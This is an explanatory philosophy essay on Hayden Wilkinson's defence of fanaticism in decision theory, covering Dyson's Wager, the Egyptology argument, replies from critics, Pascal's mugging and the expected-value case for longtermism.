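# Hayden Wilkinson on Pascal's mugging, longtermism and low-probability AI catastrophe

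## What does Wilkinson claim about tiny chances of enormous value?

In ethics and decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good, however tiny, is better than a modest good for certain, provided the unlikely good is large enough. The name was originally pejorative, and philosophers mostly bring up the view as an absurd consequence of theories they want to reject, especially expected value maximisation. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), published in the journal *Ethics* in 2022, argues that the view is true, or at least easier to accept than its denial.

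Hayden Wilkinson is a lecturer at the University of Western Australia and was until recently a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. According to Wolfson College's page *Hayden Wilkinson*, his central question is how to evaluate opportunities that have a very low probability of doing an enormous amount of good.

### Dyson's Wager

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives. Expected value theory holds that one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is greater. The theory doesn't specify what is valuable, and Wilkinson mostly pairs it with totalism, the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of value in all the lives it contains. On totalism, the millionth happy life adds as much value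 as the first, and the total has no upper limit.

Wilkinson combines a tiny chance with enormous value in a case he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would spend it on bednets and, by stipulation, would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe and that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed as a medium for computation. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, minds could run on positronium forever, and the donation has a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, expected value theory favours the research, and it would still do so if the bednets saved a billion people.

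"Surely not, says my own intuition," Wilkinson writes, and the paper is an argument against that intuition. Infinity makes the case vivid but does no essential work in it. The principle that Wilkinson defends mentions only finite amounts, and it compares two options:

- the safe option gives value v for certain;
- the risky option gives value V with probability ε, and otherwise 0.

Wilkinson defines Fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and zero value otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

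Fanaticism requires only that some V be large enough, where V is chosen after ε and v, and it doesn't specify how large. This makes it much weaker than expected value theory, on which the risky option is better as soon as V exceeds v/ε. Suppose v is one life and ε is one in a billion. Expected value theory favors the gamble once V passes 10⁹ lives. A risk-averse person who ranks gambles by the expected square root of value switches only once V passes 10¹⁸ lives, but both views are fanatical. To avoid Fanaticism, a theory has to limit how much a payoff can count, disregard small enough probabilities, or do something else equally drastic.

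The principle is strong in another respect. Wilkinson intends it to hold on every scale that represents the values correctly, so only the differences between the three outcomes matter. "0" is just a label for the worst of them, and a world marked 0 may contain billions of happy people.

A further principle, stochastic dominance, extends the argument from finite V to Dyson's Wager, and nearly everything below depends on it. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Replacing a prize in a lottery with a better one therefore improves the lottery. Since infinitely many blissful lives are better than any finite V, the research in Dyson's Wager dominates some risky option that is already better than the bednets.

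### Why not simply trust the intuition?

Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a vast reward in exchange for one's wallet, relies on the same intuitive aversion. Bradley Monton objects that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to pay off. Wilkinson responds to the intuition itself by arguing that people are bad at small probabilities. In the experiments he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in 1,000,000, and some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

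*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) replies that the conviction gets firmer with reflection, whereas biases usually don't. The experiments do support distrust of snap judgements, but they concern probabilities that everyone agrees ought to count. Showing that people wrongly neglect a 1 in 100 chance does little to show that they wrongly neglect a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. If there is a good case for Fanaticism, it must rest on what people who deny it are forced to accept.

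Wilkinson's first argument is a continuum argument, which he takes from Nicholas Beckstead. It starts with saving one life for certain. Saving 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999 seems better, and saving a vastly larger number with probability 0.999999 squared seems better still. After some 20.7 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a billion. If each step is an improvement, and betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion must say that at some step no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny drop in probability. Wilkinson admits that they may find this easy to accept. Barrett replies that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, like the boundary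 of a heap, so no single step ever seems to cross it although the whole sequence does. That seems a fair answer, at least for someone who already believes that some probabilities are negligible.

The second argument is a dilemma about scale. Suppose that getting value v for certain is at least as good as any payoff at probability ε. If some payoff at ε is still better than a smaller certain value, then multiplying every value in that comparison by the same factor can reverse the ranking, though the two choices have the same structure. Theories that cap the utility of large payoffs have this problem. If instead no payoff at ε is better than even a tiny certain value, then somewhere between ε and 1 there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that an astronomical payoff at the lower is no better than a tiny one at the higher. Theories that ignore small probabilities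 have this second problem. Barrett's vagueness makes the second problem somewhat less serious but doesn't help with the first.

### Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson relies most on arguments that adapt an old objection from population ethics. Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit pointed out that if we ought to maximise average welfare, then whether to have a child absurdly depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives count towards the average. Wilkinson contends that denying Fanaticism leads to a similar absurdity, even for totalists.

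The mechanism is easiest to see in a small table that Barrett uses. There are five equally likely states of the world, the numbers are lives, and the "background" is whatever happens far away regardless of the choice. (A probability of 0.2 is hardly tiny, but the table would need a great many columns otherwise.)

| Probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
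| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky + background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Neither of the first two options dominates the other. Once the background is added, the possible totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 for the risky option and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the safe one, all equally likely, so the risky option dominates. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must call it better, whatever they think of long shots.

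This background is contrived, because its value is lowest exactly when the gamble pays off. Wilkinson's own version instead uses the value of events in ancient Egypt, B, which the agent is uncertain about and which is statistically independent of the choice. Totalism ranks whole histories of the world, so the agent is comparing risky + B with safe + B. For any level of total value u, we can then compare how likely each sum is to reach it.

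1. Safe + B reaches u whenever B is at least u − v. Compared with B alone, the safe option helps only when B falls in the narrow band of width v just below u.
2. Risky + B reaches u whenever B is at least u, and also when the gamble pays off and B is at least u − V. Compared with B alone, the risky option helps only with probability ε, but then it helps across the whole band of width V below u.
3. So risky + B is at least as likely to reach u as long as the probability that B falls in the narrow band is no more than ε times the probability that it falls in the wide one.

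If that holds at every u, and strictly at some, risky + B dominates. What it takes is a B so spread out that no narrow band contains much of it. A normal distribution fails however wide it is, because far down in its lower tail the narrow band holds nearly all the probability that remains. A Cauchy distribution succeeds. This is a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its expected value is undefined, and Wilkinson reports that it does the job, for large enough V, when its scale is at least v/ε. With v at one life and ε at 10⁻⁹, the scale must be at least 10⁹, which puts half of the probability more than a billion lives away from the centre. (One sentence in the 2022 article has the two names the wrong way round at this point; its graphs and the rest of the argument have risky + B as the better option.)

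Someone who denies Fanaticism therefore holds that, for some v and ε, the risky option is no better than the safe one when Egypt is left out. But they must rank the risky option strictly higher once their uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough, even though nothing they do affects Egypt.

Wilkinson concedes that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out such wide uncertainty about it. But Egypt represents everything the choice doesn't affect. He cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets gives the probability distribution over the universe's value roughly the required shape, at least for probabilities down to one in a billion. If Tarsney is right, stochastic dominance alone recommends many long shots, so rejecting Fanaticism avoids fewer of them than it seemed to.

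Wilkinson thinks people who deny fanaticism are in a worse position if they also reject Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two options doesn't change their ranking. Theories with capped utility reject it. This is worse, he thinks, because the ranking then depends on what actually happened in Egypt and not merely on what the agent believes about it.

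Keeping Background Independence leads to what Wilkinson considers the worst consequence of all, which he calls the Indology objection, after the study of ancient India. Let B now be the value of events in the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and is still poorly understood. Suppose that years of digging could settle that value exactly, as b. Under Background Independence, the denier must hold that risky + b is no better than safe + b, whatever b turns out to be. So the denier already knows which verdict the research would lead to. Stochastic dominance nevertheless requires the opposite verdict before the research is done. The denier must therefore accept a ranking that they know any possible discovery would overturn, and may not adopt the better-informed one in advance.

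### Russell's objection

The Egyptian argument relies on separability, the idea that a background shared by both options should not affect how they compare. In its full form, the principle says that X is at least as good as Y exactly when X + Z is at least as good as Y + Z, for any background Z. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that full separability, stochastic dominance and Fanaticism cannot all be true. Separability and stochastic dominance already conflict if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

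The proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The game yields 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on without end. Wilkinson later gave a version that begins with a toss of a separate coin. Option H gives the game on heads and nothing on tails, and option T does the reverse. The two offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good. Wilkinson then adds H to both options as background value.

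- H + H pays nothing half the time, and otherwise pays double the game's prize: 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.
- T + H always plays the game exactly once: 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

The two lists are the same except that T + H has a value of 2 where H + H has a value of 0, so T + H dominates. Adding the same background to both options has turned a tie into a strict preference, which violates separability.

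Russell concludes that our strong intuitions about distant events cannot be trusted, and that events in another galaxy sometimes do matter to which option is better. He also describes a way to keep full separability, which is to suppose that the value of each region of the universe has an upper limit, but Fanaticism is then false. Barrett concludes that separability is a problem for everyone and that fanatics should not use it against their opponents.

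The Indology objection faces a similar problem. Russell takes it to rest on what he calls Negative Reflection, the principle that if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X is not better than Y now. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen lists, among the results against Fanaticism, that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply it is false. Two independent St Petersburg games illustrate the conflict. If we add one life to every prize in the first game, it stochastically dominates the second. But whatever finite prize the first game yields, the second will then look better to a fanatic, because Fanaticism makes a game of this kind, with large enough prizes, better than any finite outcome. So the fanatic, too, holds a ranking that she knows more information would overturn.

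### Wilkinson's repair

Wilkinson replied in *Egyptology and fanaticism*, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in June 2024 and in its August 2024 issue. He gives up full separability and keeps it only for independent options, so the background Z drops out of a comparison if learning how the options turned out would give no information about Z. This restriction excludes Russell's example, since H is not independent of itself, and it also excludes Barrett's rigged table. The argument with the Cauchy distribution survives because its B is independent of the options. Risky + B dominates safe + B, and B drops out of the comparison, so the risky option is better than the safe one, as Fanaticism claims.

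The argument in fact supports a much stronger conclusion. For any two options with different expected values, some independent background makes the one with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. So anyone who accepts the restricted principle and stochastic dominance must accept almost every verdict of expected value theory, and must therefore be almost entirely risk neutral. An opponent may well see this as a reason to re-examine the premise.

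Wilkinson asks whether there is any reason to accept the restricted principle apart from its convenience. Russell had asked the same about a different restriction, which limits the principle to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, and found no reason for it that did not equally support the full principle. Wilkinson agrees that Russell's restriction fails, because it would let our choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. He considers four justifications for his own version and rejects two.

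Wilkinson rejects two possible justifications for restricting separability. The first appeals to risk. H + H bets twice on the same side of a coin, while T + H bets on both sides, so a cautious person might well treat them differently. But caution cannot justify a principle that implies near-total risk neutrality. The second is the sure-thing principle, on which X is at least as good as Y overall if it is at least as good given every answer to some question. Combined with Background Independence, this yields exactly the restricted separability that Wilkinson wants, but it also contradicts Fanaticism and stochastic dominance, as a case with two independent St Petersburg games shows.

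The first of the two he keeps is that stochastic dominance and transitivity are more plausible than full separability, so we should save as much of separability as they allow. This explains why we must retreat from full separability, but not why we should stop at independence.

The second is more substantial. Wilkinson proposes a "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle", a sure-thing principle that applies only when every answer leaves the agent with the same pair of options, up to a constant added to all their values. Learning the value of the Indus Valley meets this condition. Learning the result of a St Petersburg game does not, because the agent then chooses between the other game and 2 lives, or 4, or 8, depending on the result, and these choices differ by more than a constant. So the principle covers Egypt and the Indus Valley but not the St Petersburg case, which is the problem case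 for fanatics. It rests on the idea that betterness depends on differences in value and not on where one starts counting, which is reasonable whether or not one accepts Fanaticism.

So the restriction does have a motive of its own, though a narrower one than the original argument suggested. The Egyptian argument was persuasive because it seemed that events unaffected by our choices are always irrelevant. Fanatics must now allow a lottery in a distant galaxy to matter if it is correlated with a coin on my desk, even though it is as unaffected as the Nile. The new principle also doesn't rule out every opponent's view. Someone who maximises the expectation of a capped utility function satisfies the sure-thing principle, and hence the shifted version, but rejects Fanaticism by denying Background Independence. The case against that opponent rests on the older complaint that the facts about Egypt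 should not count. The new principle works mainly against people who accept Background Independence and ignore small probabilities.

### Neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical

Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023; published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in November 2024) that one does not have to choose between preferring the long shot and preferring the sure thing. Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism, as he frames them, may both be false. Fanaticism is the view that rationality requires preferring the gamble when the prize is large enough, while anti-fanaticism is the view that rationality sometimes requires preferring the sure thing however large the prize.

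Tarsney first argues that anti-fanaticism, in its general form, leads to circular preferences. An anti-fanatic should prefer some fixed, certain improvement to any sufficiently small shift of probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the two outcomes are. Suppose a shift of 1 in 1,000 is small enough, and the anti-fanatic starts with 1,001 units of improvement in each of 1,000 equally likely states. The first trade adds one unit in every state but removes 1,001 units from the first state. The anti-fanatic accepts, because a certain gain outweighs a 1-in-1,000 chance of a large loss. They accept the same trade for each of the other states in turn. After 1,000 trades, every state has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so the anti-fanatic has gone from 1,001 units for certain to 1,000 for certain, despite preferring every trade.

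To avoid the circle, one must deny at least one of three claims: that preferences should be free of cycles, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, or that any outcome could be improved. Tarsney thinks the first is the most likely to be false, though still not very likely. He acknowledges that for a person who ignores only differences below 10⁻¹⁵, the cycle would need at least 10¹⁵ steps.

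Tarsney's alternative is to have incomplete preferences. An agent may then prefer neither a sure good nor a tiny chance of an enormous one, without regarding them as equally good. Such an agent can take the safe option repeatedly, let each choice make their preferences a little more complete, and refuse the last trade that would leave them with a sure loss. In practice, they can behave very much like an anti-fanatic. Tarsney acknowledges that his only argument for this position over Fanaticism is that Fanaticism is counterintuitive, and that he leaves Wilkinson's arguments unanswered.

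Those arguments do apply to a person who has no preference between the risky option and the safe one, because that person, like someone who prefers the safe one, denies that the risky option is better. If their uncertainty about the Indus Valley is wide enough, they will prefer the risky option because of stochastic dominance, while knowing that full knowledge would remove that preference. This is less embarrassing than the anti-fanatic's position, because research would leave them undecided, whereas it would reverse the anti-fanatic's preference.

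## Would Wilkinson have to pay Pascal's mugger?

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a short dialogue in which a robber who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents, or 100 livres, the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his word. The robber then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal refuses again because he thinks the man is far less likely to pay the larger sum.

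The robber then switches from money to happiness. Pascal maximises expected utility, which he counts in happy days, with no upper limit. The robber claims to have magical powers. When asked, Pascal puts the probability that the robber has them at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he has them and would use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). After hearing these answers, the robber promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The promise is worth an expected 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

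The argument depends largely on the order of the questions. Pascal commits himself to a credence in any promise at all before he hears the number, so he can't respond to a larger promise with more scepticism, as he did with the 20,000 livres.

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that assigns a hypothesis a lower probability when the shortest program that describes it is longer. Because "3^^^^3" is so short, such an AI would consider a threat to that many people only a little less probable than a threat to a thousand, though incomparably worse.

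Wilkinson treats Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions of the mugging as different problems. In Bostrom's, Pascal bargains for more happy days of his own life, although the mugger also brings up some grateful orphans towards the end. In Yudkowsky's, the victim would be paying to protect other people.

### One person's life and the whole world

Wilkinson calls Bostrom's story a compelling reductio "in the prudential context", where only the agent's own welfare is at stake. Part of the reason is Monton's objection that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to pay off. Monton is objecting to a standard defence of expected value theory, on which someone who takes the same gamble many times, with independent results, will almost certainly have average winnings close to its expected value. A man who paid a mugger every day for eighty years would make about 29,000 payments. If each had a 10⁻¹⁶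 chance of success, his chance of ever collecting would be about 3 in a trillion. Wilkinson grants that someone thinking only of their own life may reasonably care about this.

He replies that morality is different because the separate decisions of countless agents determine how well the world goes. If all these agents maximise expected value, even their fanatical choices will eventually produce good results.

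This requires a great many agents. If a billion people each take an independent one-in-a-billion gamble, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if each gamble has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success, even 10⁸⁰ agents, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would have a joint chance of only 10⁻²⁰. Wilkinson adds in a note that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers. That would make the joint chance high enough, but then we need a way to compare worlds that may contain infinite value whatever anybody does.

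The gambles must also be independent, and many long shots are not. Dyson's Wager pays off only if the universe has the right structure, so if it doesn't, every donor's gamble fails. The same is largely true of muggers who claim magic, since their claims all require the laws of nature to be different from what we think. Wilkinson says his reply is not decisive, and that an agent may plausibly care about how much value they actually produce. I think the reply weakens Monton's objection in the moral case but doesn't give anyone much reason to pay the mugger.

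Wilkinson gives another reason for the distinction in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, where he introduced an early draft of the paper. He finds it "at least a little plausible" that a person's utility for their own life should be bounded. If Bostrom's Pascal could never get more than 100,000 utils from any number of days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most 10⁻¹¹ utils, and Pascal would keep his wallet. Wilkinson thinks such a cap is not at all plausible in ethics, because it would bring back the Egyptology objection. It seems absurd that saving a stranger should matter less because the Egyptians were happy, but not that another happy day should matter less to someone who has already had a trillion of them.

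### What he says about a moral mugging

One reader of a forum summary of the paper asked whether Wilkinson would literally hand over his wallet, since anyone could recite the mugger's script to him. Wilkinson has given a partial answer elsewhere on the forum. He would accept the moral version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite heavenly reward is worth pursuing. But he thinks the mugging "seems avoidable", because it requires another agent to interact strategically with the victim. He suggests that an expected value maximiser with a richer decision rule for such interactions could probably refuse, though he calls this speculation and says he has no concrete proposal.

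Wilkinson also rejects the argument that paying is foolish because the mugger will keep coming back. Commenting as HaydenW, he supposes that losing $5 has a moral value of −5 and losing every dollar he will ever earn has a value of −5,000,000. Let p be his credence that the mugger can and will produce whatever amount of value or disvalue they claim. If the mugger threatens an outcome worse than −5,000,000/p, expected value theory recommends paying, even if it costs him everything. With p at one in a million, the threat need only be worse than −5 trillion. He says any other fanatical theory gives the same result once the payoff is large enough.

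So he accepts that a moral mugging could be a real problem for him. He assigns some positive probability to such threats, and says he would face cases like this "if anyone really wanted to exploit me".

### Bigger promises may deserve less credence

Wilkinson's calculation, like Bostrom's dialogue, keeps p fixed while the promised payoff grows. The definition of fanaticism also fixes ε first and then requires some V to be large enough. A real mugger can choose V but can't control how probable we then think the payoff is. The definition therefore allows a fanatic to refuse every offer a mugger makes, although Wilkinson doesn't draw this inference in the paper.

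Suppose paying the mugger means sacrificing one life, and the mugger promises to save N lives in return. At a fixed credence of 10⁻⁶, a promise of 10⁷ lives has an expected value of 10 lives, so expected value theory recommends paying. If the credence is instead 1/(10N), the same promise gets a credence of 10⁻⁸, and its expected value is 0.1 lives, as it would be for any N.

Some fanatics can refuse the mugger even if their credence falls more slowly than that. Suppose it is 1/(1,000√N). Expected value theory then favours paying once N exceeds a million. But someone who ranks gambles by the expected square root of value scores paying at 0.001 for every N, and scores keeping the life they would otherwise give up at 1, so they never pay this mugger. They still accept Fanaticism, because at any fixed probability some prize is large enough for them to take the gamble.

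There is some reason for credence to fall like this, because the number the mugger names is itself evidence. A swindler who has learned the victim's credence will name a figure big enough to beat it, whereas an honest magician has no particular reason to. Wilkinson may have this sort of strategic consideration in mind, though he doesn't say so. It doesn't settle how fast credence should fall. Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions is that simplicity alone makes credence fall far too slowly. Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", a lower prior for hypotheses on which one person affects a great many others. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* records Yudkowsky's criticism that this could penalise such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take seriously. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, on the website gwern.net, proposes a linear prior that limits the agent's losses,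 and separates the agent's faulty epistemology from the question of how to treat small chances of huge payoffs.

Wilkinson makes the same separation. When a commenter suggested that in practice we always assign a vast payoff V a probability below 1/V, he replied, "That'd be fine for the paper." He says elsewhere that fanaticism "isn't a claim about epistemology". But he doesn't think the suggestion covers every real case. Another commenter objected that choosing one's probabilities to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is motivated reasoning. That seems right, so the 1/(10N) rule needs support from facts about muggers.

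Fanaticism also compares the gamble only with a sure good, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether paying is better than other gambles. If paying gives a 10⁻¹² chance of saving N lives, and funding some research gives a 10⁻⁹ chance of saving the same number, the research stochastically dominates paying. This too is an inference from Wilkinson's principles. The argument works against paying only when the alternative could do as much good as the mugger promises. If the research could save at most N lives, then Fanaticism implies that some larger promise, at a fixed credence, is better than saving N lives for certain, and so better than the research.

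The risky option in the definition also never turns out worse than 0, whereas paying a mugger could, because the mugger might use the money to do harm or might punish those who pay. If such harm is more likely than the promised rescue, and as great as the promised good, raising N makes paying worse. Wilkinson accepts that we have to count the terrible possibilities along with the wonderful ones, and that this will be very difficult in practice.

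### Can anyone judge a chance of 10⁻¹⁶?

We have some reason to discount the intuition that the mugger's chance of delivering is too small to bother with. Wilkinson cites the mock jurors who treated 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 alike, and a study in which many respondents judged an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. These experiments stop far short of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but they suggest that our sense of "negligible" responds very little to the actual number. They don't give us any reason to adopt the opposite intuition about the mugger.

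Nicholas Smith offers an argument in place of the intuition. Agents with limited time can't assign perfectly precise probabilities, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes of probability 0 must allow a margin of error, and hence let them ignore anything below some small ε. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin too. That takes us to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually to ignoring everything. (Smith himself prefers a version in which the margin can shrink to suit the gamble, and that version is compatible with Fanaticism.)

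Imprecision also matters because the victim has to come up with a credence on the spot. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend who asks Pascal to plan for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Each mugger promises enough that Pascal estimates the offer is worth 1.5 utils in expectation, in exchange for a wallet worth 1. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75 utils in expectation, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise so much more that the offer is really worth over 7,500. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest, which he admits is bizarre.

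In a more realistic model, Pascal's errors are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. This biases his estimates upwards, because guessing ten times too high adds more than guessing ten times too low takes away. With one choice of numbers, he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, so he refuses a hundredfold return but accepts a thousandfold one. Allowing for error therefore gives a fanatic good reason to refuse some muggers, but the discount is always finite, so he should still pay if promised enough. A credence that keeps falling as the promise grows could justify refusing however much the mugger promises.

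### Mugger and Moonshot

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, denies that fanaticism and muggings must be accepted or rejected together. He compares two offers that would each cost him his pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises a magic spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord promises to release medicine that would save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have equal expected value. He would refuse the first and accept the second, and he thinks many people would do the same.

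If so, our reaction to muggers is not just a reaction to tiny probabilities. Kaczmarek attributes our reaction to outlandishness. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits our best understanding of the world, while the spell would force us to abandon that understanding. He first proposes that we may ignore possibilities that would require a great enough change to our model of the world. This fails when we are unsure which model is right. Someone torn between two theories of physics could ignore what both predict and treat as certain an event that only a third theory predicts, even though they give that theory a credence of 0.02. On his revised proposal, agents may ignore outlandish outcomes, and an outcome is outlandish only if it occurs solely in models that we scarcely believe.

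This would let a fanatic take long shots and still refuse magicians. But it creates problems for Wilkinson. He assumes that how good a gamble is depends only on the values and probabilities of its outcomes, so he must rank Mugger and Moonshot equally if they match in both respects. Dyson's Wager may also count as outlandish, since it depends on our universe being different from how it appears. And the principle gives less protection against a mugger who appeals to research on existential risk instead of magic, like the one in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*.

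Kaczmarek's principle covers only what an agent may ignore, though, so whether it conflicts with Fanaticism depends on how Fanaticism is worded. The forum introduction to Wilkinson's early draft says that we are "rationally required to choose" the risky option, while the published paper says only that it is better. On the published wording, paying could be better and refusing still permissible, unless we add that one must always choose the better option. A fanatic who doesn't add this could accept Kaczmarek's permission without changing how they rank the gambles, but could not do so under the earlier wording.

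| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Pascal's wager is worth taking when the stakes are moral | Wilkinson accepts it, with minor provisos |
| At a fixed credence, a large enough moral promise outweighs all one could lose | Wilkinson accepts it |
| The value of a person's own life to them is bounded | He leaves it open |
| Strategic reasoning would let an expected value maximiser refuse | He thinks it probable but has no worked-out proposal |
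| One must always choose the better option | The published definition leaves it open |
| A mugger can always win by promising more | Does not follow from Fanaticism, because credence may fall |
| Paying is better than every alternative | Does not follow from Fanaticism, which compares a gamble only with a sure good |

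## What follows for longtermism?

Longtermism is the view that in many important decisions, the best options are those that most improve the prospects of the far future. The usual argument for it multiplies an enormous number of future lives by a tiny change in the chance that those people will ever live. This argument has the same form as Pascal's mugging, except that the enormous number comes from astronomy and demography rather than from a mugger's promise.

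### The expected-value argument

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill give the standard version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They consider a society deciding how to spend its money. They claim that every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. A later version of the argument appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

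Their benchmark for near-term good is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To estimate far-future good, they need an expected number of future beings. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years and that digital minds never exist.

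| Lives gained per $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid row shows how Greaves and MacAskill get these numbers. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 km wide hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would cut this risk by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. So $100 lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, which saves about 300,000 lives in expectation if 10²⁴ are at stake. On the lowest estimate of the number of future lives, spending on bednets saves more lives per dollar than spending on asteroids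 or pandemics. Spending on AI safety still saves more than bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports the figures in that row.

Small probabilities enter this argument twice. The donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, and the estimate of the future's size comes mostly from scenarios that may be very unlikely. A one-in-a-billion credence that humanity will fill the Solar System is enough to give the middle estimate of 10¹⁸, so even if a donation were certain to prevent extinction, most of its expected value could come from a very unlikely future.

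Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the objection with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but taking it almost certainly means that the 1,000 people die and no one is saved. They regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and they make two replies.

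The first is that avoiding fanaticism may have implications that are too hard to accept. In the 2021 version they cite Beckstead and Thomas for this, whose sequence of increasingly improbable bets is close to Wilkinson's continuum argument. According to the forum *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, they also cite Wilkinson in one of their replies to suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance.

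The second reply is that a society's chances of success aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They admit that the case is less clear for individuals. At that rate, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 billion, and we rarely act on odds like that in ordinary life. Also, a helmet costs almost nothing, so the example shows that a one-in-a-million risk counts for something, but not that it counts for enough to justify leaving 1,000 people to die.

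### What Fanaticism adds

Fanaticism supports the first reply. If Wilkinson is right, nobody can dismiss the case for longtermism merely because the probabilities are low. But Fanaticism doesn't imply anything about what the probabilities are, or about whether the future will contain 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives.

Fanaticism doesn't settle whether a prize of 10²⁴ lives is enough to justify the gamble. A fanatic who ranks gambles by the expected square root of value would save the 1,000 in Greaves and MacAskill's choice, and would take the gamble only if the prize were above 10²⁷ lives. So a fanatic can consistently reject a longtermist's gamble. Ruling this out requires something close to risk neutrality, which Wilkinson defends in *Egyptology and fanaticism* using the stronger premises described earlier.

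Longtermism also does not require Fanaticism. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a billion can still fund a programme with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, provided they judge the programme as a whole and not each $100 separately.

### The Aquila game

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that, even if we grant risk neutrality, the expected-value case for longtermism faces another problem because the future may have no expected value. If so, expected value theory doesn't favour the far future over the present, because it doesn't rank any option above any other.

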